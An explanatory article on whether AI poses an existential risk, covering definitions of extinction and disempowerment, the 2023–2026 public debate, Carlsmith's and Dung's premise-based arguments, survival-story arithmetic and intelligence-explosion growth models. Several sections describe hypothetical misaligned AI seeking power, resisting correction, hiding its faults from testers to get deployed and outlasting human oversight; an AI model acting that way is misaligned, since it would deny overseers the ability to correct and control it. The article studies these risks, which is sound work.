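# Does AI pose an existential risk? The arguments, the evidence and the effect of media coverage

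## What the question asks and how it reached the public

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI leads to human extinction, or to some other loss from which humanity could never recover. The idea is about as old as computing. For decades it interested a small number of mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists, but since 2023 governments, AI companies and the press have argued about it in public. People who take the risk seriously usually worry about one of two scenarios. In one, people use AI to do enormous damage, for instance by designing a pathogen. In the other, AI systems more capable than any person act against human interests and nobody can stop them. Sceptics reply that both scenarios rest on guesses about machines nobody has built, or that they draw attention away from the harm AI already does.

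### Extinction, existential catastrophe and disempowerment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will go extinct early, or that its potential will be permanently and drastically damaged. Extinction is one of four classes of existential risk in the paper. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates forever, reaches advanced technology in a form flawed beyond repair, or reaches it without such flaws but later ruins its prospects. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that every human dies.

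Human extinction and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in very poor conditions. Humanity would survive, but the loss might be about as bad as extinction. If *Homo sapiens* instead evolved into a different species that was just as intelligent and just as able to feel, the human species would disappear, but Greaves does not consider that alone a catastrophe.

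Disempowerment is a state in which people have lost control over their collective future, whether or not they survive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how a large and materially prosperous population could reach it by handing over so many decisions to automated systems that its institutions can no longer challenge or revise them. They count this as an existential outcome only if people have also lost every realistic means of taking authority back, so a temporary loss of control does not qualify. The main distinction in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) is similar. The playbook reserves "strict" loss of control for harm that nobody can contain, notably extinction, and uses "bounded" loss of control for less absolute cases.

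All these definitions are hard to apply because they depend on permanence, which nobody can observe. Greaves points out that someone writing shortly after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last. If the regime fell a few decades later, the takeover would not, on one natural definition, have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves therefore also considers definitions based on the expected loss of value, which an observer can at least estimate at the time.

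Each of these outcomes needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that worldwide disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation, and that collapse does not imply extinction. People live scattered across the planet and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to identify what would kill the survivors of a collapse. A claim of permanent disempowerment instead requires an explanation of why people could never regain power.

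### Four terms from the AI debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Neither term marks a sharp threshold, and AI may become dangerous before reaching either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it doesn't match all of them, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

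Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compares it to a problem with contracts. A party that hires someone can rarely write down everything it wants, so a very competent contractor may, without malice, keep to the letter of the agreement and violate its spirit.

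Misuse is the use of AI to cause harm, such as through fraud, cyberattacks or the release of a bioweapon. The system may do exactly what its user intends. Bengio extends "misalignment" to cover misuse too, as a mismatch between a malicious user and the rest of society, but separate terms are clearer because the remedies differ. Making AI more obedient helps against misalignment but does not stop it from helping a terrorist.

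### Four questions in one

"Does AI pose an existential risk?" runs together at least four questions:

- Could an AI catastrophe on this scale happen at all?
- How likely is it?
- By when?
- What should people do about it?

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, studied extinction threats from AI in 2025 and acknowledged that these "cannot be ruled out", according to the L.A. Times commentary *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). The phrase means only that extinction is possible, which is consistent with a chance of one in three or one in a million, though it sounds alarming in a headline. The researchers also said that anyone trying to cause extinction would have to overcome significant constraints, which bears on how likely it is.

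A probability means little unless the outcome, cause and date are specified. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated a chance of about 5% of existential catastrophe by 2070, and raised the figure to more than 10% in 2022. That estimate covers only catastrophes in which misaligned AI systems seek power and permanently disempower nearly everyone. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Carlsmith's outcome does not require anyone to die and his period is more than four times as long.

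Sienicki and Sienicki show what a complete estimate would have to contain. Let *p* be the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let *Q* be the probability that humanity, given such a catastrophe, still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Then:

P(existential outcome) = *p* × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome with no such catastrophe)

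They supply no numbers. For illustration, if there were a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of pulling through it, the first term would be 1%. The second term covers gradual disempowerment, in which nothing collapses and no single event alerts people to the danger. Anyone who estimates the risk by imagining only disasters has set that term to zero, perhaps without noticing.

The question of when dangerous AI might arrive can also be separated from the rest of the argument. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that many readers would expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted, but notes that the main arguments do not require the systems to arrive in any particular period. Policy is even more separate, and Carlsmith does not discuss what anyone could do to lower the risk or how that work compares with other causes. Someone who thinks the danger is real may still want regulators to spend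 their time on discrimination and fraud, while someone who thinks it very unlikely may want precautions anyway.

### Which parts are philosophy

What counts as a catastrophe depends partly on values, so no experiment will settle it. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he saw it between the two wars, because the second also cancels all the history that survivors and their descendants might have had. His view is easy to accept if one measures the value of an outcome by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Greaves notes that it is harder to accept on "person-affecting" views, which hold that how bad an outcome is depends on how bad it is for someone.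 A few writers even think early extinction would be a net good because of what humans do to other animals. Disempowerment raises a similar difficulty. Carlsmith needs a separate premise to get from "AI systems disempower humanity" to "this is an existential catastrophe", and concedes that a reader who is optimistic about the future those systems would create could reject it.

What follows from having a goal is also partly a philosophical question. Philosophers can ask in the abstract whether an agent with almost any aim would have reason to keep operating and gather resources, but experiments are needed to find out whether the systems companies train have stable aims and act on such reasons.

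Bostrom argues that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. If you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave, he says, the cave is unsafe for the purpose of deciding whether to enter. This seems right, but the comparison is persuasive because we already know that lions exist and live in such places. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether there is comparable reason to suspect a danger.

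The remaining questions are empirical, though they may be hard to answer in advance. They include how capable AI systems will become and how quickly, whether training gives them the objectives their developers intended, whether companies will deploy systems they do not understand, whether people will catch failures in time to correct them, and how many people would survive if they did not.

### Loose words on both sides

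Public argument seldom keeps to these distinctions. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) complain that writers use "extreme", "large-scale", "catastrophic" and "existential" without making clear whether they mean different things. One critic of the existential-risk debate they cite is the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, whose book *Unmasking AI*, by their account, moves between lethal weapons, fatal outcomes for individuals and structural violence without distinguishing them. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, treated "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as the same thing when contrasting them with immediate risks. Equating existential risks with long-term ones misrepresents the view of people who expect superintelligence, and the risk it brings, within five years.

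On the other side, Swoboda and colleagues name Bengio, Carlsmith and an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. They say the overview uses "catastrophic" and "existential" without defining the difference. Their criticism of Bengio is correct. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, "major catastrophe" covers nuclear war, the launch of potent bioweapons and human extinction. In Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from the same year, catastrophic harm also includes severe damage to democracy and human rights. A newspaper reader who sees Bengio's name next to "catastrophic risk" therefore cannot tell whether it means human extinction or severe damage to democracy.

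Carlsmith's introduction defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and a later section refines the definition. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on extinction. Swoboda and colleagues are wrong to write that the paper offers no definition of existential risk and focuses on disempowerment that ultimately leads to extinction.

They propose using "existential risk" to mean primarily the risk of extinction, since that is what most people in the AI debate discuss. This would be simpler, but it would leave the permanent dictatorship and the prosperous but powerless population without a name, and some of the most careful arguments about AI concern those outcomes.

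### From 1965 to September 2026

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Good thought people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

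Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* developed that proviso into a full-length argument. According to the US think tank Brookings, the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned the same year that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all".

The subject reached a mass audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and its more capable model GPT-4 in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a temporary halt to developing still more powerful systems. Bengio and many other AI experts signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI,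 Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Yann LeCun, who worked for Meta at the time and had shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, publicly disagreed with both the letter and the statement.

Of the four questions, the May statement answers only the one about what to do, and only in very general terms. It gives no probability, date or explanation of how extinction would happen, so people with very different views could sign it. Some saw this as a fault. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere for AI, declined to sign partly because the text was short enough to recite during a panel discussion, and she asked for a more serious debate, as Brownell reported in *Cohere for AI head urges a more serious discussion on AI risk* (2023).

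According to Brookings, policymakers then moved away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, after two years in which international AI conferences had concentrated on safety. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the problem for more than two decades, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, humanity will go extinct. A month later hundreds of public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

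The largest surge of attention came in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and Hubinger replied with the estimate above. One post in that exchange drew more than 10 million views, according to the International Business Times report *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

The attention also drew two opposing complaints about the coverage. One is that the press inflates the risk by reporting guesses as though they were measurements. The L.A. Times commentary describes a "full-blown panic" that nearly every news site and cable show had taken up, and cites a RAND researcher who regards predictions of extinction as closer to prophecy than to forecasting. The other complaint is that the press lets weak dismissals of the risk go unchallenged. Swoboda and colleagues observe that critics of existential risk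 get extensive coverage for arguments that few scholars have set out and tested, and The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* contends that the hacking incidents of summer 2026 have made dismissal untenable. *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, in the technology newsletter Big Technology, makes both complaints, saying that the only opinions getting through are that AI has a good chance of killing everyone and that such warnings are marketing. All of these writers are giving impressions of the coverage, not measurements, and the L.A. Times piece is itself part of the disputed coverage, since it tells readers that AI is not about to wipe out humanity.

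## How the case for existential risk is put together

The May 2023 statement did not explain its claim about AI risk. Some philosophers have written out an explanation as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which step they think is wrong. Two of these arguments are especially well known. Carlsmith sets out six claims that together imply AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity could survive and estimate the probability that all four fail.

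### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith begins with humans' power over other species, which seems to come largely from the human ability to plan, learn and cooperate. Some people infer that humans should be as wary of building more intelligent agents as chimpanzees should have been of building humans, an argument Carlsmith finds suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people will shape the AI systems they build.

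He relies more on a claim about power. Money, computing capacity and influence help with almost any objective, so a capable agent with the wrong objectives has a reason to take them from people and to resist correction. That resistance would distinguish it from nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this the Problem of Power-Seeking and treat it as one of two influential arguments that AI could be catastrophic.

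The argument concerns systems with three properties, which Carlsmith abbreviates to "APS". They have *advanced* capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They *plan*, using a model of the world to pursue objectives. And they have *strategic* awareness, meaning that this model represents fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. An APS system need not be a superintelligence. The argument also does not depend on an intelligence explosion, unlike the more traditional argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct.

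The table gives the premises with Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities. Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true. The labels come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
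| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
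| Catastrophe: that outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith bases his figure for possibility on his own forecast and on studies by colleagues at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he worked for. He has doubts about the incentives mainly because collections of specialised tools might do most of the work without anyone needing a system that plans.

Carlsmith gives alignment difficulty only a 40% probability because the premise requires safe systems to be harder to build than unsafe ones that look good enough to release, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many of the unsafe systems' faults. A system could hide its faults, but only if reaching deployment served its goals and nobody caught the deception.

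If dangerous systems are tempting to use, Carlsmith thinks the less careful developers will probably use them and put pressure on the rest to follow. He gives a 35% chance that this won't cause a trillion dollars of damage, partly because he expects "warning shots", smaller failures that give people a chance to act first. Damage of a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the loss of human control over the world. He therefore puts the chance of disempowerment at only 40%, even if every earlier step has gone wrong.

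The product is 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. He reports that low and high inputs give results from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. The May 2022 note raised the total to more than 10% but gave no new values for the individual premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had come to think more likely.

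Someone who now regards possibility and incentives as settled, and keeps the other four figures, gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 9.9%. Keeping the other four is questionable, though. When Carlsmith judged how hard alignment would be, he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on it. If powerful systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time.

### Dung's variant

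Thorstad cites the philosopher Leonard Dung's argument for near-term disempowerment as a related presentation of the same case. It has five premises and runs to 2100:

1. People will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they can build it, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
4. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
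5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

Dung defends each premise as true and invites readers to supply their own probabilities. The last premise is nearly true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. Any doubt about whether people could fight back therefore applies to the first premise, whereas Carlsmith puts most of those doubts near the end, under disempowerment. A reader who accepts Dung's first premise because AI is improving quickly has also accepted that people would fail to stop such an AI if it tried to disempower them.

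Dung's third premise is also easier to satisfy than Carlsmith's claim about alignment. Dung expects many companies, states and eventually small groups to be able to build such systems. If so, a single failure would make the premise true, even if most developers succeed.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from an argument with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. They describe two ways for each premise to fail and call these "survival stories":

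- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some extremely powerful AI has the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable it.

They then raise difficulties for each story. A technical plateau short of superintelligence might not be enough, because millions of AI systems at roughly human level might still be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. A ban would need agreement among rivals who each stand to gain by continuing to develop AI. Accidents might lead to such an agreement, as the Hindenburg disaster ended airship development, but governments have not banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year.

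Alignment in this scheme requires only that the AI have no reason to destroy humanity. It might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave for space. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such indifference would not last, because a company whose AI had left would build another that it could use. Oversight has to work for a very long time against systems that keep improving. For illustration, if the risk of failure were 0.1% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand years would be about 63%.

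To get a probability of destruction, they multiply the chances that the stories fail. Let *t* be the chance of a technical plateau, *c* the chance of a ban if there is no technical plateau, *a* the chance of alignment if there is no plateau of either kind, and *o* the chance that oversight works if everything else has failed. Then:

P(destruction) = (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*)

A pessimist who gives each of the four stories a 10% chance puts the chance that all four fail at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. An optimist who gives each story 90% gets 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand. Someone who gives each story 50% gets 6.25%.

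Small differences in the inputs therefore grow quickly. The pessimist thinks each failure is nine times as likely as the optimist does, and destruction 6,561 times as likely. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this factor to the chance of survival, which differs only about threefold, at 34% for the pessimist and 99.99% for the optimist. They also miscalculate the risk for a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%. They put it at roughly 24% to 81%, but 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316, so the range should begin at about 32%.

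Neither slip affects the main conclusion, that anyone who estimates that the risk is very low has to be quite confident about at least one part of the argument. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity. Extremely powerful AI then has a 20% chance of arriving, and for the total risk to be below 5%, alignment and oversight together must have a more than 75% chance of working. The arithmetic seems right, but whether 75% would be overconfident depends on evidence about actual systems.

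The results are not comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years rather than to 2070, which makes every survival story harder to believe. A technical barrier that lasts fifty years is much more plausible than one that lasts three thousand. They also define destruction differently, as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Their definition leaves out a world in which AI systems govern but people still run their own private lives, which Carlsmith could well count as disempowerment.

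### The same arithmetic, opposite impressions

The two arguments have the same mathematical form. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates his premises as six ways for things to go well: people can't build the systems (35%), they can but have no strong incentive to (20%), and so on. Catastrophe requires all six to fail, so its probability is still about 5%. In the survival stories argument, catastrophe likewise requires four failures: science must fail to block powerful AI, governments must fail to ban it, alignment must fail, and oversight must fail.

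The impressions differ because a cautious reader tends to give low probabilities to the claims an argument depends on. Cappelen and colleagues observe that people naturally call stories of destruction speculative, and they think stories of survival deserve the same treatment. Suppose a reader finds every claim about future AI speculative and gives each one a 30% chance of being true. If catastrophe requires four such claims to be true, its probability is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If survival requires at least one of four such claims to be true, the probability of catastrophe is 0.7⁴, or 24%, which is about thirty times higher even though the reader is equally sceptical in both cases.

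Cappelen and colleagues welcome this shift because it requires sceptics to explain how humanity would survive. Nate Soares goes further in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022). He argues that humanity survives in only a narrow range of possible outcomes, and he puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

But a burden of proof is not evidence, and who bears it should depend on the stage of the argument. Before anyone has shown that extremely powerful AI is coming, a sceptic can reasonably ask why anyone needs to explain how humanity would survive it. If systems exist that could destroy humanity and have a reason to, it is reasonable to ask what would stop them. The argument from survival stories is therefore more persuasive about alignment and oversight than about a technical plateau.

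### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The commonest danger is to treat dependent premises as independent. The probability that two claims are both true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and not, in general, P(A) × P(B). If A and B each have a probability of 50%, the chance that both hold is 25% when they are independent, but it can be anything from 0% to 50% when they are not.

Carlsmith's premises depend on one another. Thorstad points out that the leading arguments for both alignment difficulty and power-seeking appeal to instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals favour the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this claim is true in the form the argument needs. Suppose also that if it is true, each of the two premises independently has an 80% chance of being true, and that if it is false, both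 premises are false. The probability that both premises are true is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32%. Each premise considered separately has a probability of 40%, and multiplying those figures gives only 16%, because it counts the doubt about instrumental convergence twice.

Carlsmith avoids this mistake by making each premise's probability conditional on the earlier premises. Thorstad's restatement drops the conditions. This doesn't affect his paper, which doesn't multiply probabilities, but anyone who did so using his version would wrongly treat the premises as independent. The same mistake is possible with the survival stories, because they may fail together. For example, a race between companies could both prevent a ban and lead developers to skimp on alignment and oversight. Cappelen and colleagues use conditional probabilities for this reason, and note that strategic conflict between AI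 and people would undermine both alignment and oversight.

Even with the right formula, the inputs are hard to judge. To estimate the probability of disempowerment, a reader must imagine a world in which misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and people did not respond adequately to earlier warnings. Governments in that world may be less competent than the reader would otherwise assume, but the damage may also have frightened them into acting. Carlsmith doubts that people adjust their estimates enough when they imagine such a world, so they may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

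The estimate also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. People hesitate to give any claim about the future a probability above, say, 90%. At 90% each, six premises give a combined probability of 53% and twelve give 28%, even if the twelve are just the original six divided more finely. Critics call this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith checked his estimate with a three-premise version, 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, which also gives about 5%, but he concedes that the check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of six. A shorter argument is not necessarily more reliable, because merging steps can hide how many things have to go wrong, and some events really do have many preconditions.

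Carlsmith's premises also leave out some routes to catastrophe. His figure is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system might seek power without having all three APS properties. He also sets aside catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes another route, which needs no coordinated power-seeking by AI. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise caution that the pathways to disempowerment need not all share one structure. If such routes are likely, the risk could be large even if one of Carlsmith's premises is false.

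A list of survival stories has the opposite weakness, since omitting any way of surviving makes the estimated chance of destruction too high. Cappelen and colleagues consider several odd cases, such as rival AI systems that hold one another in check, people who merge with AI, and luck. They fit most of these under alignment or oversight, and they allow for "other survival stories". If the pessimist from the earlier calculation gave that category a 20% chance, the chance of destruction would fall from 66% to 52%. The estimate can also be too low if readers credit a story with more safety than it provides, for instance by forgetting that obedient AI can still be misused.

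In principle, Carlsmith's method gives a lower bound on the risk, and a list of survival stories gives an upper bound. If both were applied to the same outcome and period, with accurate inputs, the true figure would lie between them.

### Which premises need their own evidence

Critics have attacked every part of the argument, though they have mostly left incentives alone. Thorstad lists objections to possibility, disempowerment and catastrophe, and himself objects to the reasoning behind alignment difficulty and power-seeking. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims. Researchers can test one such claim, that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, without settling the rest.

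Whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe is mostly a question of values. Four other claims need separate examination, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others:

- AI systems will become far more capable than people in ways that bring power, and neither technical barriers nor a ban will prevent it.
- Some of these systems will have goals that conflict with human interests and will seek power to pursue them.
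- Such systems could kill or permanently overpower nearly everyone before people managed to stop them.
- People could bring about a comparable outcome through misuse, or through a gradual loss of control, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

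## Will AI become far more capable than people?

Carlsmith argues that AI can become dangerous without becoming superintelligent, but how far and how fast its abilities grow affects every later step of the argument. If they grow slowly, people have years to notice failures and correct them. If a system slightly better than its designers could produce a vastly better one within months, people might not get a chance to correct their mistakes. Such a rapid jump in ability is called an intelligence explosion, and until 2026 the argument about it was almost entirely theoretical.

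### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Machines that can design better machines won't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than the one before, but capability levels off at about 21% above the first machine's.

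In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers divided the argument into premises, each on the assumption that no disaster or deliberate decision intervenes:

1. People will build AI about as intelligent as they are.
2. If they do, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon afterwards.
3. If that happens, AI will soon follow that is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

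The third premise fails if the improvements shrink too quickly. Chalmers therefore proposes a "proportionality thesis", under which more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10% better than the last, the 73rd successor is more than a thousand times as good as the first. The time this takes depends on how quickly each machine designs the next.

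Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. The gap in design ability between them seems small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two replies. The example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it is little evidence that gains would stay proportionate later. And many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different. Both replies seem right, but they only remove a reason to believe the thesis and don't show that it is false.

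### A growth model with a threshold

A simple model from the economics of research makes the question more precise. Let *A* be the level of AI technology and *L* the amount of research labour. The rate of progress is then

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^φ × *L*^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 0.5, a company has to quadruple its number of researchers to double its rate of progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. φ measures how past progress affects new progress. It is higher when past progress provides better tools and lower when it uses up the easy discoveries.

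While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research instead, and AI that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour, *L* grows in step with *A*. The equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(φ + λ)

Dividing by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *A*^(φ + λ − 1). If φ + λ is greater than 1, this rate rises as *A* rises and growth accelerates without limit. If the sum is 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If it is less than 1, the rate falls as *A* rises. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − φ − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

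| | φ + λ = 0.5 | φ + λ = 1 | φ + λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Ten doublings together | 75 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

In the right-hand column, *A* becomes infinite after about 3.4 years. Nothing real does that, so some limit that the model leaves out must take effect first. The important question is how capable AI has become by then. Intelligence also grows explosively in Bostrom's illustration in *Superintelligence*. Thorstad reports that it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

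The left-hand column also ends in a thousandfold improvement. Superintelligence is therefore still possible if the sum is below 1, but people would have decades to prepare.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth in intelligence that advocates expect to follow. He considers sustained explosive growth so unusual that predicting it requires exceptionally strong evidence. For example, a famous 1960 model extrapolated the population growth of its day and predicted an infinite world population in 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

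His second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip research is another example. Its productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept up with Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, only by putting far more labour and capital into the research.

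But the chip figures put φ + λ above 1, the threshold for an explosion. Capacity doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. For the growth rate to stay constant in the model, (1 − φ) × 21.5 must equal λ × 4.2, so 1 − φ is only about 0.2 × λ. The sum φ + λ is then greater than 1 for any positive λ. If research labour had grown in step with chip capacity, progress would have accelerated. Falling productivity shows that φ is below 1, but this prevents an explosion only if λ is too small to make up the difference. Nobody has established φ and λ for AI research, and they may be less favourable to an explosion than they were for chips.

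Thorstad's points about bottlenecks are harder to answer. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chip factories, mines and power stations take years to build, and transistors are already close to the size of atoms. AI research also needs experiments, and however quickly an AI system thinks of them, running them takes up scarce chips. In the model, this would keep useful research labour from growing in step with *A*.

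Still, a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one, which could be more than institutions can handle. Thorstad objects to claims of growth through several orders of magnitude, but allows that diminishing returns may matter little to research that goes only modestly beyond current knowledge. Much of the case for existential risk requires only this more modest growth.

His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If he is right, this is a serious problem for the growth model, because research labour would lag far behind *A*.

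How much a linear improvement matters depends on the scale. Every 400 points of difference in chess rating multiply the stronger player's expected score relative to the opponent's by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites advocates to supply a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, now has a candidate. It estimates the length of tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives this length as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026.

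Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tasks are tidier than real work, because a test needs answers that a machine can mark. Figures from OpenAI support the objection. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's tests had given a weaker model a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person twelve hours. However, the success rate at OpenAI had been only 23% in March. AI does worse at real work than on the tests, but it is improving quickly at both.

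### Slow institutions and sixty years without an explosion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish inventing AI methods and building products from the much slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production around the new motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or professional bodies require evidence of safety. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance and human stubbornness limit what any intelligence can do.

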